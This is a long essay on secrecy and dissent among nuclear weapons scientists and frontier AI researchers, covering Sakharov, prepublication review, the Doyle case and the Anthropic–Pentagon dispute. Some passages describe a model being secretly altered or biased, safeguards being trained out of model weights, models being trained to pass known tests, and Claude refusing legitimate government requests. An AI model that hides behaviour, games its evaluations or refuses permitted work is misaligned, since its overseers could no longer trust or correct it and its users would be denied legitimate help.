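On 9 October 1975 Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize. The authorities refused to let him travel to Norway because he was "an individual possessing knowledge of state secrets", according to his account in Time. A former Reuters reporter recalled in The Moscow Times (2010) that officials especially objected to his visiting a member of NATO. Sakharov replied that his weapons work was long over, and that he had always kept silent about it in public and would continue to. His second wife, Elena Bonner, who was already abroad for medical treatment, accepted the prize for him. On the day of the ceremony he was in Vilnius, attending another dissident's trial.

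The Soviet government had some reason for concern. Sakharov had left the weapons programme only seven years earlier, and what he knew about Soviet warheads could still have been useful to a foreign government. American law also forbids former weapons scientists to disclose what they learned.

But keeping Sakharov in Moscow did little to protect those secrets, since he could have told them to any of the correspondents who came to his flat. Bonner pointed out that scientists who were still doing secret research often travelled abroad if the government considered them politically harmless. Kurchatov visited the British nuclear centre at Harwell in 1956, while he was running the Soviet project, and talked there about fusion research that had recently been secret. Officials seem to have cited secret knowledge as a bar to travel only when they distrusted the traveller's politics, and Sakharov could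 not refute their claim that he knew too much to leave by revealing what he knew.

### What protected him and what he lost

Sakharov's rank protected him for a long time. When a KGB general invited him to join the Communist Party in 1948, he refused and condemned the arrests of innocent people, an answer that could have ruined someone less useful to the bomb project. Because he never joined, he was also free of Party discipline. After 1968 he was able to return to the physics institute in Moscow where he had started his career. But rank alone does not explain why Sakharov spoke out, since Khariton also had a high rank and did not.

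Sakharov's savings probably made it easier to risk his salary in 1967 and 1968, when he was supporting a wife and three children. After his first wife died of cancer in 1969, he gave all his savings to a cancer hospital and the Soviet Red Cross.

Sakharov also depended on people with much less protection than he had. The Medvedevs, Amalrik and unknown typists got his essay *Reflections* to readers he could not have reached through official channels. Amalrik later went to prison for his own writing. A driver from Dushanbe received three years in a labour camp for mailing *Reflections* to a friend, while Sakharov continued to do physics in Moscow.

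The KGB watched Sakharov closely. Its published file, listed report by report in the Stalin Digital Archive, includes memoranda from Andropov to the Party leadership about Sakharov's last visit to the Installation, the bugging of his flat and the spread of samizdat.

On 22 January 1980, a few weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, police seized Sakharov in the street and took him to the prosecutor's office. An official told him that he had lost his awards and would have to live in Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. The decree revoking the awards was dated 8 January, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Exile of Sakharov*, so the authorities had apparently prepared the move at least two weeks earlier. Sakharov refused to return the medals because he thought he had deserved them. He opposed the government's policies but had not disowned his work on the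 bomb.

He was never tried, although he said he was ready to face a trial openly. At first Bonner carried his writings out of Gorky and held press conferences for him in Moscow. According to sakharov.space, she made more than 100 trips before a court sentenced her in 1984 to exile in Gorky too. Although Bonner had never worked on nuclear weapons, the Politburo, the Party's top committee, considered what conditions to impose when it discussed in 1985 whether to let her go abroad for medical treatment. The Bukovsky Archive's *Andrei Sakharov* records that the KGB then reported her written promise not to meet the foreign press.

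The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, telephoned Sakharov in December 1986, and Sakharov returned to Moscow on the 23rd. In 1988 he finally attended a Pugwash conference, held on the Soviet coast of the Black Sea.

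## The duties of cleared scientists today

American scientists who disagree with weapons policy today have far more freedom than Sakharov had, but before seeing any secrets they must sign agreements that restrict what they may publish, in some cases for life.

### What a cleared scientist agrees to

Everyone with a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement, promising never to give classified information to anyone not authorised to have it. People with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), mostly intelligence that needs extra protection, also agree to submit writings on related subjects for prepublication review, in which officials check them for secrets. According to *Edgar v. Haines*, the ACLU's summary of a lawsuit against the system, prepublication review applies to millions of current and former government employees, including some who never had access to sensitive information.

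The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) explains the rule against confirming classified information that others have already published. It forbids "comment", which includes anything that helps an uncleared person find classified information or confirms that the information is classified or accurate. Reading a published article is not normally a comment. Collecting articles on nuclear weapons is also allowed, as long as the collection isn't limited to those that contain classified information. A scientist may cite a well-known book that contains classified information if most of the book is harmless and the footnote does not lead readers to the classified passage.

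Selective silence can also give a secret away, so the department suggests a standard reply that it does not comment on "this type of information". Anyone who intentionally confirms a secret can face administrative, civil or criminal penalties. The department's May 2026 proposal would allow the regulation behind this policy, among others, to expire in 2031.

### From manuscript to publication

Suppose a retired weapons physicist who once had SCI access writes an essay on missile defence. She uses only published sources, but the subject is close to her old job, so she sends the manuscript to her former agency before she shows it to an editor. The reviewers may consult other agencies whose secrets the text could contain before they approve the essay or ask her to delete or reword parts of it. If she disagrees, she can argue with the reviewers and appeal to more senior officials. If that fails,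 she can go to court, publish without the disputed passages, or publish everything and take the risk, as Kenneth Ford did with his book on the hydrogen bomb.

The courts' position comes mainly from the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for the review he had agreed to in 1968. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Court still ruled six to three that Snepp had broken a duty of trust, and it gave the government all his profits from the book. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

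The majority reasoned that a former officer may reveal something harmful without realising it, because the agency knows more about what could expose a source. It relied on testimony from the CIA's director that some sources had stopped working with the agency and that foreign intelligence services had complained. It also preferred taking Snepp's profits to holding a trial for punitive damages, where the government might have had to reveal more secrets to prove its case. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to protect secrets and Snepp had revealed none. He added that no law authorised the government to take the money.

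The majority had a good argument for requiring review, since authors cannot check for dangers they don't know about. The penalty is harder to defend, because an author who reveals nothing loses the same share of the profit as one who reveals a great deal. It also does little to deter most scientists, who earn little or nothing from journal articles. Losing a clearance would do much more harm to a scientist who still works in the field.

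Under *Snepp*, authors must submit their work for review, but they don't have to accept every deletion. The Supreme Court noted that if Snepp had submitted the book and the two sides had failed to agree, the CIA "would have borne the burden of seeking an injunction". This helps authors who are willing to contest a deletion, but others may drop the passage or the whole article to avoid a dispute with an agency they depend on.

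In April 2019 five former officials, represented by the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, challenged the whole review system in court. They argued that agencies did not tell authors clearly what to submit and gave officials sweeping discretion to suppress speech, according to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*. A district court dismissed the case, *Edgar v. Haines*, in 2020. The Free Speech Center at MTSU reports that in June 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the former officials could sue because of self-censorship, but upheld the rules as a reasonable way to protect national security. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*.

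Because the case ended before trial, no court examined evidence about how reviewers treat particular manuscripts. The officials sued the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, so the ruling did not directly concern the Department of Energy's laboratories. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to the laboratories.

### Losing a clearance

Nobody has a right to a clearance, and officials can withdraw one without proving that its holder did anything wrong. At the Department of Energy, people whose clearances are in doubt can put their case to an administrative judge. Dam (2025) decided one such case in September, five months after it was filed, in *Personnel Security Hearing*.

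Courts rarely overrule clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy denied a clearance to a worker at a submarine base, and he lost his job as a result. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial, because the executive branch decides whom to trust with secrets. The board could still check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance and whether it could have moved him to a job that did not require one.

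Lower courts have applied this principle to people who say a security decision was a reprisal. Justia's *U.S. 4th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes the case of Nathan Mowery, who accused an intelligence agency of religious discrimination and retaliation. The court rejected his suit because it could not hear the claims without reviewing the merits of the agency's decision. Judges are poorly placed to predict who will leak secrets, which is a reasonable argument for deferring to officials. But deference also allows an official to punish a dissenter through a decision that courts will not examine.

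Losing a clearance usually ends a weapons specialist's career, because few employers do weapons work and nearly all of them require one. The specialist also loses access to new secret information, as Oppenheimer and Sakharov did.

### Reporting wrongdoing

A cleared scientist can lawfully report a problem involving secret information to someone authorised to hear it, such as an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency. A 1998 law also lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies take urgent concerns to the intelligence committees of Congress, normally through an inspector general. The law covers serious abuses and violations of law, but expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

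In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered agencies not to retaliate against people for protected reports, including by taking away their clearances. Congress put similar protections into law in 2014. An employee can appeal within the government, but the statute gives no right to take a clearance dispute to court.

Most scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories work for contractors, and the Department of Energy has a separate programme for them, Part 708. It protects people who report a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority. They must report it to their employer, a member of Congress or a responsible official, so an article in a newspaper or journal does not count. The programme would probably protect an engineer who warns that a warhead could explode by accident, but it would not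 protect one who argues that the country should not have the warhead.

The department updated the programme in 2019. An investigator now examines the complaint, an administrative judge holds a hearing, and the director of the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals can review the result, according to a decision by that office (2026). An employee who wins can get their job back, along with lost pay. But many complaints may never get that far. *In the Matter of Cara Zosh* (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026) concerns a Los Alamos employee whose complaint an official dismissed in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

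Inspectors general also became less secure in their jobs in January 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once. Scientists who report misconduct to an inspector general depend on that person's independence.

### James Doyle's article

James Doyle, a political scientist, worked on nuclear nonproliferation at Los Alamos for about 17 years. In his spare time he wrote "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons", an article for the London journal *Survival*. He called nuclear deterrence a "myth" and supported President Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, interviewed Doyle and some of the officials involved, and published the fullest account of what followed.

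Doyle showed a draft to a senior manager who, he recalled, told him to balance it with arguments in favour of nuclear weapons. Doyle and his supervisor both remembered that nobody mentioned classified information at their meeting with the manager. The laboratory did not require staff to submit work written on their own time, but Doyle submitted the article anyway. The classification office cleared it for unlimited release on 29 January 2013, and it appeared online on 1 February.

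Scott Gibbs, one of Doyle's superiors, said a scientist in the weapons programme had complained that the article might contain classified information. Within hours he heard that staff of the House Armed Services Committee had raised the same concern. On 7 February the laboratory's chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, met Doyle and three others trained to classify documents. Doyle and the three others thought the article was unclassified, but Gerth overruled them. Officials at the Department of Energy and the State Department later agreed with Gerth, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014).

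Nobody asked *Survival* to withdraw the article, but Doyle could no longer discuss or even name it. Security officers demanded his home computer, which held drafts, and he complied after they said he would lose a day's pay for each day he refused. He later found that they had missed a copy.

The laboratory suspended Doyle's main clearance for a month because he had resisted. It also stopped sponsoring his SCI access to information on foreign nuclear programmes, and so withdrew it. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, told the Center for Public Integrity that Doyle could have appealed against a revocation but could not challenge a withdrawal. Gibbs said the withdrawal resulted from a routine review, since people keep such access only while their projects need it.

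Officials never publicly identified the secret. Jay Coghlan, the director of a group critical of the laboratory, thought it could only be the word "Israel", according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015). The US government does not officially acknowledge that Israel has nuclear weapons. Coghlan's guess fits the involvement of the State Department, which has no authority over atomic energy secrets. It also fits Gibbs's remark that officials had long disagreed about whether the material was classified.

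Gerth may have applied the rules correctly to Doyle and still treated him differently from other authors. Doyle (2015) wrote in *Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a letter to the Secretary of Energy, that Gerth had cleared an article with the same information for a laboratory magazine in April 2013. David Clark, who reviewed the episode for the laboratory, called the confusion over the rules "an unacceptable situation". But he concluded that everyone had acted in good faith and found no evidence that the laboratory had infringed Doyle's intellectual freedom. He did not explain in detail how he reached that conclusion. He recommended telling staff clearly that they must submit private writing related to their work.

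### Complaint and dismissal

In November 2013 Doyle filed a retaliation complaint under Part 708. An official dismissed it in January, partly because the programme excludes people who improperly disclose secrets while making a protected report. On appeal, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals found that this exclusion did not apply, because Doyle had disclosed the information in a journal rather than in a report to an official. The office still ruled against him, finding that "a debatable assertion" that someone had misapplied classification guidance did not reveal a substantial violation of law. On this reading, Part 708 does not protect an author who challenges a doubtful classification unless the error is fairly clear.

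Los Alamos dismissed Doyle on 8 July 2014, two weeks after that ruling and a day after the Center for Public Integrity asked the department about his case. Bradley (2014) reported in *At Los Alamos* that the laboratory attributed the dismissal to a series of layoffs. It told Doyle the layoffs were due to budget concerns, but he believed his dismissal was retaliation for the article.

Some evidence supports the laboratory's explanation. Doyle's former supervisor, who said colleagues respected him, also said funding for his kind of expertise had become hard to find. Managers would probably have needed more than a day to arrange a layoff, so the reporters' questions may not have caused it. But Nuclear Watch New Mexico counted only 14 layoffs that year among more than 10,000 employees, and Doyle was in an open dispute with managers. These facts justify suspicion, but they do not prove that the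 laboratory dismissed him because of the article.

In September, Frank Klotz, who oversaw the weapons laboratories, asked the Energy Department's inspector general to investigate whether Doyle's article had contributed to his dismissal. Birch (2014) reported in *Senior DOE Official Wants Probe Into Firing of Los Alamos Dissident* that the department had meanwhile rejected Doyle's claim that officials had improperly classified the article.

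The department accepted Doyle's second complaint, about losing his job, in November. Jacobson (2015), in *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst*, reported that mediation began in January. The laboratory had offered him three and a half months' severance pay, but he wanted 18 to 24 months' because, at his age, he had no other local employer where he could have an equivalent career. In August 2015 the laboratory's contractor asked the department to dismiss the second complaint. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the inspector general had still not done the investigation Klotz had requested almost a year earlier.

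## What AI researchers can know and say now

Most people who build advanced AI have never signed a government secrecy agreement like the ones that bound James Doyle. They work for private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and mostly keep their employers' secrets. But some of these companies also supply the US military, which has its own secrets.

### Secrets inside the companies

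An AI company's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can try to remove its safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic described new controls that required two people to authorise access to the weights of its strongest model. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Weights are large files, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft.

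OpenAI has restricted what its own staff know about unfinished work. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that people developing a model code-named Strawberry had to check that colleagues were in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. This is a need-to-know rule, but its effect is milder than at Oak Ridge because colleagues outside the tent still knew what kind of product their company made and could use the model once it was released.

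The companies also publish less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Gregory Breit's committee also delayed papers in 1940, but it had no commercial reason to do so. When a company withholds a paper today, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing so for public safety or to protect its market share.

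There are real security reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. According to Willison, Amodei also wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. The security argument is weaker for abilities that are already freely available. Information Age reports that Kimi K3, a model with openly available weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has test scores comparable to those of the industry leaders.

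Companies can learn a good deal about how ordinary customers use their models. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and when Anthropic found out, it worked with the government to fix the problem. An individual Anthropic researcher still may not be able to look up what a customer is doing, because companies have good privacy reasons to keep most staff out of customers' conversations.

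### What Anthropic could see at the Pentagon

Anthropic knows far less about how the US military uses Claude. The details became public in 2026 through a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

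On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to protect government systems from sabotage and subversion. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, in California and Washington.

The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users give Claude. It also cannot alter a model or shut it down after the Pentagon has deployed it. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot access the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. The usage restrictions are only contract terms. Anthropic wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, that it could influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment".

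Anthropic's clearances did not change this. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon had granted Top Secret clearances to the company's facilities and personnel, which allowed it to support classified projects. But a clearance doesn't override the need-to-know rule, and the Pentagon evidently saw no need for Anthropic to read the prompts. Giving it access would be a security risk, because prompts about a military operation could reveal the operation, and a connection that let Anthropic monitor Claude or switch it off could give an enemy a way in.

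Yet the Pentagon first justified the designation by claiming that Anthropic might have this kind of control. In a memorandum of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In May the government was still arguing that Anthropic might "pull the plug", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). By August its lawyers in California had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models, and argued instead that the Pentagon could not trust the company to protect the integrity of the models it supplied.

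That is a more plausible worry, because Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and could in theory hide something in it. But the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each version before approving it, and the judge noted that the government had not explained in its record why such tests would miss a hidden bias.

Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting a say in operations. He said its leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its restrictions. If he was right, Anthropic would have learned something about a secret operation from each call while there was still time to affect it, and the Pentagon had good reason to refuse. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

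Michael's other example is harder to accept. An Anthropic executive had apparently asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, and Michael cited the question as a sign of the company's "hostile posture". The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Other suppliers may now hesitate to ask how the military uses their products, though there is no direct evidence of this yet.

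On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish a critic. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation, made under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law concerned a supplier's actions rather than its motives.

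National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the D.C. Circuit counted restrictions trained into a model as manipulation. Training is the only stage at which Anthropic can limit military use by technical means, and under this ruling such limits can be grounds for excluding a supplier. The decision may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

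The court records describe only Anthropic's arrangements, so it is an inference that other companies see as little of their models' classified use. OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful purposes", according to Reason's opinion video *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. Altman said that prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons remained, but Reason points out that these apply only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control. An OpenAI researcher who read those terms would know roughly which uses are allowed, but not how the Pentagon is using the model.

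### What employees may say

AI researchers can usually criticise government policy without asking an official first, but their contracts may stop them from criticising their employers. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to disparage it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and the company released former employees from such promises if they were one-sided.

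The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous according to The Hill, published an open letter. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risks. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

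A confidentiality agreement can protect model weights, unreleased research and customers' data. A ban on disparagement is harder to defend on security grounds, because an employee can call a company reckless without revealing any of these. Kenneth Nichols similarly tried to control speculation as well as secrets in 1945. AI companies rarely publish their employment contracts, so it is hard to tell how common disparagement bans still are.

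California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Those employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

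The new protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but not of every danger.

SB 53 also requires large AI developers to disclose more to the state than to the public. They must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish.

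The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects employees who report to the authorities and, in limited cases such as imminent danger, those who go public. It works through the laws of member states, so it does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco. The directive also does not change national rules on classified information, and the AI Act itself does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

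US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, Congress or their own supervisors, and no employment contract could take away that right.

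Laws like these protect people who report danger or wrongdoing. They are much less useful to someone who simply thinks the company should not build its next model, and Part 708 has the same gap for weapons scientists. The First Amendment offers little help because it restrains the government, not private employers. California does, however, bar employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

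Many AI employees do speak out. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI, although their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms that Anthropic had refused. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Groves had kept the scientists in Chicago and Los Alamos from comparing views, which these employees could do in public. In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in the Washington case.

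### "Pacing the Frontier"

A much larger group of employees made a public appeal on 28 July 2026. Their central request, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, was for the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were not asking for an immediate halt. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the tools would make it possible to slow down if that ever became necessary.

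The signers turned to Washington because no company could safely slow down alone. Even if every laboratory wanted more time, one that stopped would fall behind the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers acknowledged this openly.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list of signatures on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Szilard's petition had 70 names, and none of them belonged to the people running the Manhattan Project.

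The signers based their appeal on facts their employers had already made public. Their letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens with the hope of a "dramatically better future" and then states that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". If AI systems take over this work, progress could speed up by an amount that is hard to predict. Signers could make this argument without disclosing internal test results. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, for example, added a comment about AI's achievements in software engineering and mathematics, according to Information Age.

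But this also made the appeal harder to check. Outsiders could read that the companies believed they were close, but much of the evidence for that belief was inside the companies. A sceptic could suspect the signers of exaggerating the power of their employers' products, and someone who had seen better evidence might not have been free to publish it. The atomic scientists had the same difficulty in their 1945 campaign.

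The appeal isn't strong evidence that AI employees are free to dissent, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Sakharov was in a somewhat similar position when he published against nuclear tests in 1958, since Khrushchev also wanted to halt testing. The letter on military AI is a better test of that freedom, because its signers asked their employers to refuse terms the companies were reportedly considering.

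Nearly a quarter of the first signers, 267 people, kept their names off the public list even though their chief executives or chief scientists had signed. Some may have feared retaliation, and others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

### What the government keeps private

In August 2026 the White House said it had discussed a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of advanced models with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor reported that the government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. Safety advocates objected, and Semafor's columnist acknowledged that nobody would accept secret safety tests for cars or new medicines.

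The columnist still saw a case for secrecy. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government an early understanding of new models, including their value for cyberattacks and defence, and that the government would want to keep this knowledge private. A developer that knew the exact tests might also train its model to pass them. These are good reasons to hide test questions and some results, but they do not explain why the public could not see the general standards. In 1949, Oppenheimer's committee similarly proposed describing what a hydrogen bomb would do without revealing how to ignite one.

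The Pentagon has also become less open about who runs its AI work. It recently renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website listed only its head and his deputy after the change, while earlier versions named other officials. Spokespeople would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence.

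Vincent reports no security reason for removing the names. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty, so a disorderly reorganisation may partly explain the removal. Even so, AI researchers now have less information about who is responsible for the military's use of a model.

None of this restricts what AI researchers may say, but new rules could come from two recent task forces. The Justice Department announced one on 5 November to coordinate its work on AI. According to National Law Review, this task force will develop guidance on prosecutions. Its stated targets include foreign governments, criminal organisations, and companies or individuals engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The publication mentions no plan to classify AI research.

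The other is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to coordinate the government's AI strategy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times reports that the White House has released few details. The reported charter names Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, as one of three vice chairs.

The charter reportedly proposes studying whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Under such a rule, officials would know much more about what happens inside the companies, but whether employees and the public also learned more would depend on how much the government published. The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff.

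## What secrecy would change in a state-run AI project

Private companies still build America's most capable AI models. Some people want the government to take over this work, and others expect it to. In a state-run AI project, many employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would need security clearances, and much of what they know about their own models would become classified.

### Proposals for a government project

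The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) the top recommendation of its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the report, quotes its proposal for broad contracting authority, which would let the government pay AI, cloud and data-centre companies to do the work.

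That recommendation was mainly about money and speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued earlier in 2024 that such a project would also have to be secret. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility sealed against eavesdropping for handling the most sensitive secrets. They might not become government employees, since the companies could work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, but they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave".

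RAND, a research institute, published a more technical account of what it takes to protect a model, which defines five levels of security. *Security*, a talk, describes the lowest level as defence against amateurs and the highest as defence for a model that a state has made a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading companies were between the second and third levels.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report, told Tschirhart and Stockton (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that an AI Manhattan Project would need the highest level of security. Its attackers could have more than 1,000 staff, including hackers, spy recruiters and people who tamper with hardware. But Nevo did not think everyone would have to work in a SCIF, because most researchers never need to read the full model's weights. He would isolate small groups and leave most staff much freer than they would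 be under Aschenbrenner's plan.

In *Locked Down*, published in August 2026, Leicht argued that some form of state control was coming whether or not anyone planned it. He described officials with no specific legal authority telling companies that they wanted to be involved in decisions, and the companies agreeing. He accepted that the security risks were real but feared that the intelligence agencies or a few political appointees would end up in control.

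### The case for secrecy

The threat of theft is the strongest reason for secrecy. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it, whereas a spy who stole the plans for an atomic bomb still needed plutonium and factories. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared the theft of weights to the Nazis getting a duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

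He thought training methods needed protection even sooner. He estimated that stealing them could help China as much as having a computing cluster ten times larger. Only dozens of people at a company needed the key details of any one method, so managers could vet and separate those people. He pointed out that some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

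Secrecy could also prevent misuse, because people who have a model's weights can train out its refusal to help with a biological weapon.

A more troubling reason for secrecy is to keep rivals from learning that the United States is close to automating AI research. A rival that knew might hurry its own work or attack the project. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the technology safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. A government that agreed might decide to hide its progress as well as its methods. Theft and misuse are reasons to guard weights and methods, but they do not justify hiding the project's progress, which the public would most need to know about.

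Aschenbrenner also relied on Fermi's graphite measurements, and wrote that the physicists had imposed secrecy "just in time". *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study by Mark and Scher (2025), cites the same episode. The episode is weak support, since secrecy probably had little to do with Germany's failure to use graphite.

Strict secrecy would slow research. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might wait years for a clearance or never get one. Aschenbrenner argued that working at 90 per cent of full speed is better than losing the whole lead to theft. That is true if secrecy slows work by only 10 per cent, but he used the figure as an illustration and did not measure it.

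### The Atomic Energy Act and AI models

Some of what AI models produce may already be secret by law. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data. This could be true even if the model was trained only on public documents, because Judge Warren accepted in the *Progressive* case that combining public facts could create a secret.

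Zhang and Henderson distinguish between models that a company runs on its own computers and models whose weights it publishes. A company that runs the model itself can filter the answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be Restricted Data. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer control what people ask. If users could extract nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights might be born secret, or at least the ones that hold the secrets. Those would be very hard to find, because researchers still understand little about how models work inside.

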